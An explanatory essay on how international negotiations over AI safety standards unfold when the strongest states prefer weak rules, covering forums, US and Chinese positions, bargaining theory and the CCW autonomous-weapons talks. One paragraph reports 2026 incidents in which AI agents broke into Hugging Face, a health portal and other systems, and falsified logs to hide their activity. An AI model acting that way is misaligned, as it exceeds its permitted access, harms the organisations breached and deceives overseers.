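# How international negotiation over AI safety standards proceeds when the strongest actors prefer weaker rules

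## What is being negotiated, and who wants weaker rules

An AI safety standard is a rule meant to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI systems by setting out how people should build, test, release or use them. Governments and companies negotiate these standards at international summits, in United Nations bodies, at treaty conferences, in technical committees and in direct talks between two states. Much of the argument concerns general-purpose models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Its main focus is frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable of these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

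Negotiators are discussing several types of standards. In pre-release testing, the developer or a government institute examines a model before the public can use it, for example to find out whether it would help someone break into a hospital's network. A risk threshold is a level of danger, set in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell an authority, or one government to tell another, when a system has caused or nearly caused harm. In an audit, outsiders check whether a company does what it has promised. Limits on use ban particular applications, such as letting software decide on its own to launch an attack.

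Two rules of the same type can differ greatly in strength, and one can be weaker than the other on any of four counts:

- Content is how much the rule demands. In an executive order of June 2026 President Trump asked developers to give the US government a month's access to advanced models before publication. An earlier draft had 90 days, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) recounts.
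- Legal force is whether anyone must obey. Participation in that same review is voluntary, Newsday (2026) reported, so a developer that declines breaks no law.
- Scope is which systems, actors and situations the rule covers. In November 2026 Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed, on the US account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Much then depends on what counts as major.
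- Verification is how others can find out whether an actor complies. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 and agreed to bring in outside auditors, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for no common auditor and no single testing method.

Secrecy also weakens verification. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind his June order, because outsiders cannot judge compliance with terms they have not seen.

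A text can be strong in one respect and weak in another, and negotiators trade one off against the other. In 2023, the G7 governments produced the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for model developers. Companies now report on their practices through a framework that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The code is soft law, meaning written commitments without legal force, but the reporting gives it a modest form of verification that some binding treaties lack.

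### The forums

The forums where states negotiate differ in who takes part, how a text passes and what it binds anyone to do. In the table below, a consensus rule means that a text passes only if no participant formally objects.

| Forum | Members | Decision rule | Legal force of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits (UK 2023, South Korea 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026) | Governments, companies and others at the host's invitation | No formal rule; each government chooses whether to endorse the text | None: voluntary declarations |
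| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Majority vote, two-thirds on important questions; many texts pass without a vote | Resolutions on AI are recommendations |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (autonomous weapons) | More than 120 states, including the US, China and Russia | Consensus | New protocols bind states that accept them |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; the US and other non-members helped negotiate its 2024 AI convention | Drafters seek consensus; ministers can adopt a treaty text by two-thirds | Conventions bind states that ratify them |
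| G7 | Seven states, with the EU taking part | Consensus | Political commitments |
| Technical standards bodies (ISO and IEC) | National standards bodies, which send experts, many from companies | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Voluntary, unless a law or contract makes them compulsory |
| US–China talks | Two governments | Both must agree | Political understandings so far |

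The literature review *International AI Institutions* points out that small groups such as the G7 can often move faster because their members already agree on a good deal. But they leave out important countries, and the G7 does not include China. The General Assembly includes every UN member state. Axios (2025) reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, hopes to use the Assembly's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to align national rules. The US government has refused to give the UN that role.

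### Where the main actors stand

A strong actor in these negotiations is a state or developer with such a large share of frontier AI capability that a standard would have little effect without its participation. Among states, only the United States and China clearly qualify.

The US government objects above all to international bodies with authority over AI. In the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), its delegation told a UN committee that efforts to control AI through global bodies were "counterproductive". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, repeated the point at the New Delhi summit. The United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, said Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, and prefers rules for particular uses and sectors, built out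 of existing law. Yet at the same summit the US endorsed the Delhi Declaration, which refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, having stayed out of the Paris statement a year before. Brookings reads this as openness to soft commitments. Trump's own language in November 2026 fits that reading. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, but also said that AI needed watching. ("SI", for superintelligence, is his administration's term for AI.)

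China supports a larger role for the UN. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* attributes this partly to strategy, since UN-based governance offers the Chinese Communist Party a chance to weaken US leadership and gain influence as Washington withdraws. In his November meeting with Trump, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the official news agency report carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But China resists verification. According to the London policy institute Chatham House, it cannot accept provisions that would give third parties access to confidential training processes or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone with a copy to run it. On this account, China would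 refuse the inspections that would show whether anyone kept to the general principles it favours.

The European Union has gone furthest in passing binding law, with its AI Act of 2024, but has since softened its position. Chatham House describes a shift from safety towards competitiveness amid pressure from industry and fear of a US backlash. It also notes that France and Germany lobbied to weaken the Act's requirements for the large models that other products are built on. The EU's later code of practice for general-purpose AI is non-binding, though most major AI companies have agreed to follow it.

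Middle powers, states with influence but little frontier AI of their own, call for stronger rules more readily than they negotiate for them. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, many governments called for human control, accountability and transparency, according to the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington. But Chatham House argues that such states worry more about access to chips, data and models, most of which must come from the US or China, and that this makes them less keen on strict governance. As a summit host, India also had good reason to keep the text easy to sign, because it wanted many states to endorse it. Its technology minister told reporters that he aimed to "maximize the number" of endorsing states and hoped for more than 80, Common Dreams reported.

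The developers' stance is mixed. Competition rewards secrecy and speed, so companies have commercial reasons to resist disclosure, limits on capability and outside checks. Before Trump signed the June order, industry figures and the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser, pushed back against the longer review window, according to a consultant cited by PPC Land (2026). Three months later Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Some of the companies' leading staff go further in public. VOA reported that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that researchers would have to depart from the "default path" if people were to stay in control of far more capable systems. In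 the passages VOA quoted, he did not ask for a particular law.

### The case for weaker rules

The most familiar reason for wanting weaker rules is that strict ones would hold back innovation. Trump told an interviewer that he would accept reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, in *Bessent*). The serious version of the argument is that lost benefits are harder to see than accidents, because regulators can count an accident's victims but nobody can name the patients whom an unbuilt medical tool would have helped. Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, whose potential, in his view, governments left unrealised for decades out of fear. The argument is strong against licensing or long waits before release, but much weaker against a duty to report incidents, which delays no product.

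Others say it is too early to set rules, because negotiators would have to specify what to measure and evaluators do not yet know how to measure it well. Brookings describes discussions in New Delhi about models that outgrow existing tests. *International AI Institutions* cites a related worry about scientific bodies, since nearly two decades of multilateral assessments preceded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and there is far less scientific agreement about some AI risks than about climate change. If states wrote a numerical threshold into a treaty now, it might mean little in two years, and treaties are slow to amend. These problems are a good reason to keep technical detail out of hard law, but they do not justify refusing testing and reporting, which is how governments would get the missing evidence.

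Kratsios also argued that a focus on safety "entrenches incumbents" and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. A company with thousands of staff can absorb fixed costs for audits and paperwork that would put a start-up out of business. But the size of this problem depends on which developers a rule covers. According to Chatham House, OpenAI's chief executive has projected that a single future training run could require $100 billion in capital. Testing would cost little by comparison, and a rule that applied only to developers on that scale would leave small companies alone. The large companies' resistance to costly rules is weak evidence against the argument, since a company can dislike a rule and still gain from it relative to smaller competitors.

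Between Washington and Beijing, the strongest motive for weaker rules is the fear of falling behind a rival. "Whoever wins SI wins", Trump said after meeting Xi. If advanced AI gives the first country to have it a lasting military and economic advantage, even a short delay could do a country more harm than the accidents it prevents, and a rule that only one side obeys would give the other the lead. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also argued, in an interview reported by Frudd, that American frontier laboratories are the best protection against attacks with foreign models. But the fear of falling behind is a reason to oppose only one-sided or unverifiable rules, since a limit that slowed both countries equally would leave their relative positions unchanged. Whether they could trust such a limit depends on verification, where China's objection to outside access is hardest to overcome.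 Bessent made one exception, saying that human control over major military operations had nothing to do with competition.

### Preferences differ by issue and change

No government wants weak rules on every issue. The US administration rejects UN governance, but in September 2026 it agreed with China to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). None of these steps gives an outside body power over American companies.

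Positions have changed within months. On 24 September 2026 Trump said of AI that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). By 20 November he was announcing "joint guardrails" with Xi. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing, so his stated aim has changed, but the strength of any resulting rule remains open. Europe has moved in the opposite direction, as has the British government, which came to office promising AI regulation and then, according to Chatham House, concentrated on attracting US investment.

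Several incidents in 2026 made the risks more concrete for negotiators. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents (programs that pursue multi-step tasks without supervision) built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia's government later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. The White House accord therefore includes a commitment to keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.

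Other pressures besides these incidents were at work when the American tone changed. KJZZ mentions growing technology outages in the United States, which led Trump to replace the White House cyber director, and midterm voters' opposition to the unchecked growth of data centres.

### Realism and institutionalism

Scholars of international relations offer two broad explanations of how such negotiations turn out. Realists such as John Mearsheimer argue that outcomes mainly reflect the distribution of power and the interests of the strongest states. Institutionalists, building on Robert Keohane's work, argue that rules, information and repeated dealings let states reach and keep agreements that power alone would not produce.

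Chatham House makes a realist argument that the United States, where many of the largest AI companies are based, has no incentive to constrain them by international agreement when it can regulate them at home. *International AI Institutions* describes mechanisms closer to institutionalism, in which forums help governments find compromises between their interests, put normative pressure on them, and can set informal standards when talks on a binding treaty stall.

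Realists and institutionalists make different predictions about what happens when the same actors negotiate under different procedures. Realists expect the terms to reflect the actors' relative power whatever the voting rule, chair or venue. If a majority adopts a stronger text over a strong actor's objection, they expect that actor to stay out or carry on as before. Institutionalists expect the terms to change with the procedure, and expect monitoring and the prospect of future dealings to lead the actors to comply with some of those terms.

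Real cases seldom separate realist explanations from institutionalist ones. When a body that works by consensus produces a weak text, a realist will point to the power of the state that objected, and an institutionalist to the rule that let the objection count. Strong states also help to choose the forum, so a link between procedure and outcome may itself be a product of power. Changes in preference are also open to both readings. A realist can attribute Trump's move towards guardrails to a new calculation of American interest, and an institutionalist can attribute it to the dialogue that began in September. Comparisons are more informative when the same governments, wanting much the same things, faced a different procedure.

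## How the ability to do without an agreement limits its strength

A government deciding whether to accept a safety rule compares the rule with what it expects to get if the talks fail, or if it stays outside an agreement that others have made. This expected outcome is its walk-away value, and the rules it prefers to that outcome make up its acceptance range. A government that expects to do well on its own can turn down most of what others offer, including rules that a government with worse prospects would accept despite disliking them.

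### A worked example

Suppose the strength of a rule runs from 0 (no rule) to 10. State A, a strong actor, has an ideal of 3. A second strong state, B, has an ideal of 4, and a group of other states, M, has an ideal of 8. Each loses one point for every step between the rule it gets and its ideal, so under a rule of 5, A loses two points, B loses one and M loses three.

With no rule, A loses 3, so it will accept any rule under which it loses 3 or less, which means any strength from 0 to 6. (At exactly 6, A is indifferent, which counts as acceptance in this example.) B loses 4 without a rule and accepts 0 to 8. M loses 8 and accepts anything on the scale. In general, an actor whose ideal is *i* and whose loss without agreement is *w* accepts strengths from *i* − *w* to *i* + *w*.

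All three would accept any rule from 0 to 6. But they all prefer 3 to any weaker rule, so they bargain over the range from 3 to 6.

Now suppose that A leads in AI and gains from unregulated competition, so that it loses only 1 when there is no rule. A then accepts only rules from 2 to 4. Its upper limit has fallen from 6 to 4, although neither A's ideal rule nor M's desire for strong rules has changed. The lower limit rises too, because the example assumes that A would lose its competitive gain by signing even a very weak rule. A and M can now bargain only over rules from 3 to 4.

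A single scale hides that an actor can want a strong rule on one count and a weak one on another. China's ideal, for example, would be higher on content than on verification. One number for B averages the two, and a deal could fail on verification alone even where the totals overlap.

### The least enthusiastic party

The political scientist Arild Underdal formulated the law of the least ambitious programme in a 1980 study of fisheries management in the North-East Atlantic. When management needs the agreement of all significant parties, and they judge a regulation only on its own merits, he wrote, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Hovi and Sprinz quote this wording in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006) and list the assumptions behind it: decisions require the consent of every state they apply to, states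 act on the consequences they expect, and each state cares only about its own gains and losses.

The law can be read as an upper limit, meaning that no rule above 6 can pass in the first version of the example. This is true almost by definition. Hovi and Sprinz read the law more strongly, as a prediction that the least ambitious position wins, which would put the rule at 3. Unanimity alone does not produce that result, because A also prefers a rule of 4 or 5 to no rule.

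The order of voting can decide which rule is adopted. Suppose the parties vote on a rule of 3 and, if it fails, on a rule of 5, and nobody can credibly threaten to walk out. M blocks the 3 because it knows that A will accept 5 rather than nothing. If the vote on 5 comes first, A blocks it because it knows that M will then settle for 3. But if A loses only 1 without a rule, no order of voting will get it to accept 5. Procedure can change the outcome only within the range A accepts, and that range is limited by how A would fare without an agreement.

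In 1998, Underdal narrowed the law to pivotal parties, those that the others cannot do without. Hovi and Sprinz point out that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change entered into force although the United States had repudiated it, so even a superpower may be unable to block an agreement. In AI, M could likewise adopt a treaty without A, but the treaty would not cover most of the developers whose models cause concern, so A could still prevent it from being effective.

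The law also depends on what happens when talks fail. Underdal assumed that each state would then decide for itself, but sometimes an existing rule stays in force. Suppose a rule of 5 already exists and changing it takes unanimity. A now loses only 2 if talks fail and accepts 1 to 5, while M loses 3 and accepts only 5 or more. The only rule both accept is the existing one. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of a British-led attempt in 1996 and 1997 to limit the powers of the European Court of Justice, which failed because the proposals needed the support of every member government. Because an existing rule is hard to weaken under unanimity, reluctant states have a reason to resist the first rule harder, at least if they cannot easily leave later.

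One of their cases comes close to refuting Underdal's law. In the 1980s, Britain was the least ambitious government in talks on a European directive to limit pollution from large combustion plants. The directive needed unanimous approval, but Britain gave way after other governments compensated its former allies and left it isolated. A defender of the law could answer that isolation itself had begun to harm Britain, so it was no longer judging the directive on its merits. That defence would be convincing only with evidence of the harm other than the concession itself. Clear evidence against the law would be a case in which a state whose consent was essential accepted a rule outside the range it found acceptable, even though it received no compensation or linked deal and its position outside the agreement had not worsened.

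### Power and the choice among acceptable deals

Even when the acceptance range is wide, the parties have to settle on one point in it. Economists call a deal Pareto-efficient if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off, and the set of such deals is the Pareto frontier. In the example, every rule from 3 to 8 is on the frontier, since raising it helps M and hurts A. States can often agree that they need a deal and still fight over which one. Stephen Krasner's 1991 article *Global Communications and National Power* argued that relative power mostly determines which deal they reach.

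Krasner drew his evidence from four areas of communications. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), states disagreed about basic principles and power was very unequal. They developed no international regime (a shared set of principles, rules and procedures), and stronger states did as they pleased. In telecommunications and the allocation of radio frequencies, power was more evenly spread and states needed to coordinate, because two stations on one frequency disrupt each other. States created regimes in these two areas and changed them when new technologies shifted bargaining power. Krasner accepted that institutions mattered for solving coordination problems and that everyone would have been worse off without them, but he denied that they explained who got the better terms.

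This argument fits part of the AI record. The United States and China agreed to a channel for reporting incidents, where both gain from knowing quickly that an attack was an accident. Washington has refused to accept the disputed principle of giving the UN authority over AI. It would count against the argument if weaker states regularly obtained terms close to their ideal, or if better information changed the terms while power stayed the same. A fair test has to measure power before the terms are set, for example by shares of computing capacity, because a test that infers power from the terms will always find that the powerful win.

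Krasner starts from deals that leave everyone better off. Lloyd Gruber, in *Ruling the World* (2000), argued that strong states can also get others to join arrangements that leave those others worse off than before. When a few governments cooperate among themselves, they remove the old situation as an option for everyone else. Gruber argued that Mexico joined the North American Free Trade Agreement partly because an earlier deal between the United States and Canada had already made staying outside more costly.

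Suppose another state, N, wants no rule and loses nothing without one. A and B adopt a rule of 3 and sell advanced chips only to countries that sign it, so outsiders lose 4 points. N signs because losing 3 points is better than losing 4, although it would prefer to have neither the rule nor the restriction. Its signature shows that joining was better than staying out, but not whether N gained from the agreement as a whole.

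Gruber's account would be wrong about a case if the late joiners had always preferred the new arrangement to the original situation, or if states that stayed out lost little. In AI, this pressure to join is mostly potential so far. Chatham House describes Pax Silica, a US-led grouping, as organising cooperation around supply-chain security and economic advantage. If membership came to govern access to chips, the group's leaders could attach safety conditions that outsiders would find hard to refuse. Strong actors that prefer weak rules could use the same leverage to attach weak conditions, or could attach none.

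### Why high compliance can go with shallow rules

A rule that passes may still change very little. In the mid-1990s, a group of international lawyers and political scientists found that states mostly keep their treaty commitments even with little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement mattered less than realists thought. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that states choose which treaties to make, and tend to choose ones they can easily keep. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before, possibly because it has switched to easier music.

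One measure of a treaty's difficulty is depth of cooperation, the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A state that already planned to cut pollution by a fifth can comply with a treaty requiring that cut without extra effort. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, adds that states are often unsure how burdensome a commitment will be to carry out, which gives them another reason to negotiate agreements that largely restate existing practice.

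Downs and colleagues also modelled why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. In their example, two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to equal cuts. Each is tempted to raise its own tariff while the other keeps its tariff low. As the cuts get larger, this temptation grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. A victim can punish cheating by abandoning cooperation for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of never cooperating again cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Other payoffs would give different numbers, but weak enforcement would still support only modest rules where states can gain by cheating. James Fearon later argued that states also bargain harder over terms that will bind them for a long time.

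The historical evidence in the article is mixed. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles at about the existing level. The second agreement left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Both fit the argument well, since each side could comply while doing much of what it had planned. Evidence from trade also supports the argument, because when governments made deeper commitments in the talks that created the World Trade Organization, they also made retaliation against violators far more automatic.

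Later arms treaties are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. One eliminated a class of shorter-range and intermediate-range missiles, and another cut strategic warheads by 40 per cent, with little provision for enforcement. They concede that these may be deep agreements, but suggest that the Soviet system whose behaviour they would use for comparison no longer existed. That answer fits the treaties of 1990 and 1991 better than the missile treaty of 1987, which the Soviet Union signed four years before it dissolved. It also carries a risk, since a critic can always explain a deep agreement by saying that the parties no longer wanted the weapons. A series of treaties would count against the thesis if they forced large changes from earlier plans and lacked serious enforcement, yet states still complied.

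Counting kept promises is therefore a poor way to measure the success of AI agreements. If neither Washington nor Beijing ever planned to let software decide on major military operations, perfect compliance with their November 2026 understanding on human control would be little evidence that it restrained them. To judge the White House accord with six companies, an assessor would likewise need to know what testing and auditing the companies had planned before they signed, and which plans they then changed.

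### What the United States and China can expect without a deal

AI capability is concentrated enough that the leading states are well placed without any agreement. Chatham House reports that China's AI investment was set to reach $98 billion in 2025, and that private AI investment in the United States reached $110 billion. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the American one excludes public money, but together the two countries outspend the rest of the world.

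The American lead is larger in computing power. Tom's Hardware (2026) put the planned capital spending of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for 2026 at about $725 billion, up 77 per cent on the year before. Much of that pays for the data centres where developers train and run models. Such forecasts date quickly: Chatham House had cited an industry estimate of $527 billion for the large cloud companies worldwide. Nvidia, an American company, designs leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. Nvidia's position gives Washington influence over what others can buy, and it has used that influence against China through export controls.

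The American lead is shorter in the models themselves. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes, based on existing trends, that the best US models remain about seven months ahead of China's. So the United States is closest to state A in the second version of the example, with a real lead but no guarantee of keeping it. China is behind, but it can build advanced models without American consent, so it is in a far better position outside an agreement than most countries are.

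Other states can refuse to sign a weak text, but refusing does Washington and Beijing little harm and could endanger the refusing states' own access to technology. Group M has less bargaining power than its size suggests, because its members lose the most from having no rule and have the least to withhold.

Chatham House concludes that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both the United States and China at present, because the United States is free to regulate at home and China objects to inspection. On this view, both would still talk and issue declarations, since neither gives up anything by doing so. The understandings of late 2026 are consistent with this view, as none is known to give either side, or a third party, access to the other's models.

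The claim that the United States has *no* incentive to reach an agreement goes too far, however. An American law cannot restrain a Chinese developer, and a model from either country could do damage in both, so the United States would gain from an agreement that also restrained China. It is unclear whether it values that restraint more than its own freedom to move ahead. An enforceable agreement reached now, with real access for inspectors and no crisis beforehand, would refute the Chatham House view.

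### Competitive deregulation

If one state relaxes its rules to move faster, its rivals may relax theirs to keep up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that talk of an AI race has become a standard justification for such deregulation. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win. His evidence includes OpenAI's warning to the US government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. He also cites a bill that would have stopped American states from regulating AI for ten years. The House of Representatives passed it that May, but it was not enacted in that form.

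Abiri argues against the belief partly on the ground that sacrificing oversight makes strategic sense only if the speed gained produces a lasting advantage. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. A year later, Finke estimated that the United States was still about seven months ahead. The two findings are consistent, because a small difference in scores can take months to close, but they show that the lead has persisted as well as that it is easy to erode. Someone who wants to race could reply that even a few months would matter if the leader used its models to speed up development of the next generation.

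He also disputes the cost of regulation, noting that well-designed environmental rules have often encouraged innovation and done little harm to competitiveness. That is reasonable evidence about reporting or testing duties, but weaker evidence about a cap on the computing power used to train models, which would slow development by design.

The race argument can describe two situations. In one, both governments would prefer mutual restraint to mutual deregulation, but each fears that the other would cheat. No agreement is then bad for both, so each would accept a wide range of rules, and the obstacle is trust. In the other, a government expects to win and prefers an unregulated race to any deal that would limit it. This is the case in which A loses only 1 without an agreement, and better verification would not persuade it to sign a rule of 5. Both situations produce the same weak regulation,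 but if one side offered an equal and verifiable limit, the other's response would help show which situation applied.

It is also hard to show that rivalry causes deregulation. Abiri himself says the idea persists because companies prefer freedom and politicians prefer simple stories. If so, governments might deregulate anyway and cite China as the reason. If rivalry were the main cause, rules should loosen when a rival catches up and tighten when it falls behind. Trump's June 2026 order moved slightly towards oversight while the race continued, but the order is voluntary, so it is weak evidence against the claim.

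### How walk-away value changes

Institutionalists object to the assumption that how well a powerful state does without an agreement is fixed. In *The Demand for International Regimes*, Keohane (1982) set out to explain why self-interested states would seek international regimes by mutual agreement. He needed to assume only that states could sometimes do better with shared rules than without them. Even a dominant state needs others to go along with it. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane wrote that hegemony "depends on a certain kind of asymmetrical cooperation", and gave as an example the economic institutions that states built under American leadership after the Second World War.

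State A's range shows how much such changes can matter. The table starts from the first version of the example and varies A's range, while everyone's ideal rule and the ranges of B and M stay the same.

| Situation | A's loss with no rule | Rules A accepts | Range left for bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 | 0 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
| A gains 2 from unregulated competition | 1 | 2 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
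| B catches up and A's gain disappears | 3 | 0 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
| Shared accidents then add 2 to A's expected loss | 5 | 0 to 8 | 3 to 8 |

In the last row, A would accept even M's ideal rule of 8 rather than have no rule, although it still likes 3 best. Where the parties settle between 3 and 8 would depend on power, as Krasner argued, and on procedure. The arithmetic also favors weak rules because it assumes that any agreement would prevent the extra accidents. If only rules of 5 or more prevented them, A would have another reason to reject weaker ones.

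When B catches up, A's advantage shrinks, but B may become more confident. If parity were worth 2 points to B, it would lose only 2 without a rule and would accept rules from 2 to 6, so a rule of 7 would remain out of reach even if A came to accept it. Near-equality can also convince both governments that they might still win. Accidents that threaten both countries, by contrast, make the lack of an agreement worse for both.

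Finke uses the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent for the effect of fear. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke argues that states later accepted international inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they might otherwise have seen as too costly or intrusive, because they strongly believed in that danger. He assumes that governments negotiating limits on AI would take its risks as seriously. He bases this partly on a public statement by leading AI figures from the United States and China, but governments may not share the fears of scientists and executives.

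Chatham House accepts that positions could change, but expects durable governance to emerge only in a crisis, once inaction is clearly more politically damaging than coordination. It also says that governments still poorly understand the harm failure would do. This makes the institutionalist argument more plausible than a crisis theory suggests, because the value of walking away depends on what a government expects to happen, and evidence can change that expectation before a disaster does. A reporting channel that revealed repeated near misses could make a government less confident about going without rules.

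The incidents of 2026 are a partial test of whether AI accidents make going without an agreement less attractive. The Hugging Face break-in came in July, and by September Washington and Beijing had agreed to their dialogue and incident channel. The timing is consistent with such an effect, though domestic pressures on Trump were growing at the same time. An accident caused by a country's own developers may also lead it to regulate at home, which it can do without conceding anything to a rival. A country has a stronger reason to seek an international rule when the danger comes from models that its own laws cannot reach.

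## Consensus, majority voting and the rules of procedure

The decision rule determines whose objection can stop a text. Under consensus, a text must be acceptable to every participant. Under majority voting, it needs only enough supporters, and governments that dislike it can vote no and stay outside. In October and November 2026, many of the same governments discussed autonomous weapons in two UN forums, one that votes and one that works by consensus, and produced different texts.

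### How a conference reaches consensus

Consensus is less demanding than a unanimous vote, which requires every government to vote yes. Under consensus, a government that dislikes a text can stay silent, let it pass and then put its own interpretation on record.

The talks on lethal autonomous weapons make the procedure easy to follow. Once someone has activated such a weapon, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The drafting takes place in its Group of Governmental Experts, roughly as follows:

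1. The parties agree on a mandate. The group's 2023 mandate, which a conference paper from the United Nations (2025) repeats, told it to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". The parties had therefore not decided whether the result would be binding.
2. The chair circulates a draft, and delegations go through it section by section. In one session, a United Nations transcript shows, the chair planned to hear initial impressions of a subsection before starting a first reading of it.
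3. Words that some delegations reject stay in the draft inside square brackets.
4. Delegations look for wording that the objectors can accept, often in private. They may choose a weaker verb, narrow the scope or leave the hardest question for later.
5. The chair presents a text without brackets and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the group has adopted it.

The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), opens with a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems. A bracketed phrase before the definition would limit it to the convention the group works under and to the draft itself. Keeping the phrase would make the definition harder to cite in another forum. The draft also states that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A government can therefore offer a concession early and withdraw it if the others give nothing in return, but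 a single late objection can also reopen the whole text.

Negotiators can argue over one word for years. China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia and the United States are among the states that insist on keeping "lethal" in the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. A rule on lethal systems could leave out weapons designed to injure people or destroy equipment.

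### Formal equality and bargaining power

Consensus gives every state the same formal power to block a text, whether it is Panama or the United States. Richard Steinberg's 2002 article *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* examines why powerful states accept this. He studied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war trade treaty, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which succeeded it in 1995. GATT's rules gave each member one vote and allowed majority decisions, but from about 1959 its members took nearly all such decisions by consensus.

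Steinberg distinguishes two ways of bargaining under the consensus rule. In law-based bargaining, states stay within the rules. Each can block a package, so it passes only if it leaves everyone better off, and the gains are roughly balanced. In power-based bargaining, states also use leverage from outside the rules, above all the size of their markets. A large economy can offer access to its consumers or threaten to take its trade elsewhere. The members still adopt the result by consensus, but large economies have more influence over it, although no rule grants them that, and some countries may end up worse off.

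Richard Steinberg found that GATT and WTO members launched trade rounds through law-based bargaining and closed them through power-based bargaining. The closing stage mattered more because it produced the binding law. In the Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994, many developing countries had resisted new obligations on intellectual property and services. The United States and the European Community put all the agreements into a single package, joined the new WTO and withdrew from the old GATT. A country that refused the package would have lost its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. As in Gruber's account of the North American trade agreement, the strong states had made it impossible for others to keep the status quo.

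According to Steinberg, powerful states keep consensus because it is useful to them, an arrangement he called "organized hypocrisy". They learn from objections how far other governments will go, which helps them draft a package that will pass, and a text that nobody opposed looks more legitimate than one that a few states imposed.

Steinberg's evidence on the end of the Uruguay Round is strong, since the withdrawal from GATT is documented. Later events fit his argument less well. The next round, which began in Doha in 2001, never produced the comprehensive agreement its sponsors wanted. In 2014 India held up a deal on customs procedures until it obtained assurances about its public food stocks. A defender of Steinberg could say that India's market had grown large enough to count as power, but India needed the formal veto to use that power.

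The argument also needs adjusting for AI, because the strongest members in the trade talks wanted an agreement and needed others to join, whereas on AI they have often preferred no new obligation. Under consensus rules, they can block one with an ordinary objection and don't need hidden leverage.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The CCW's parties took up lethal autonomous weapons in 2013. They held informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016 and created the Group of Governmental Experts at the end of 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any advance towards binding rules at the 2021 Review Conference.

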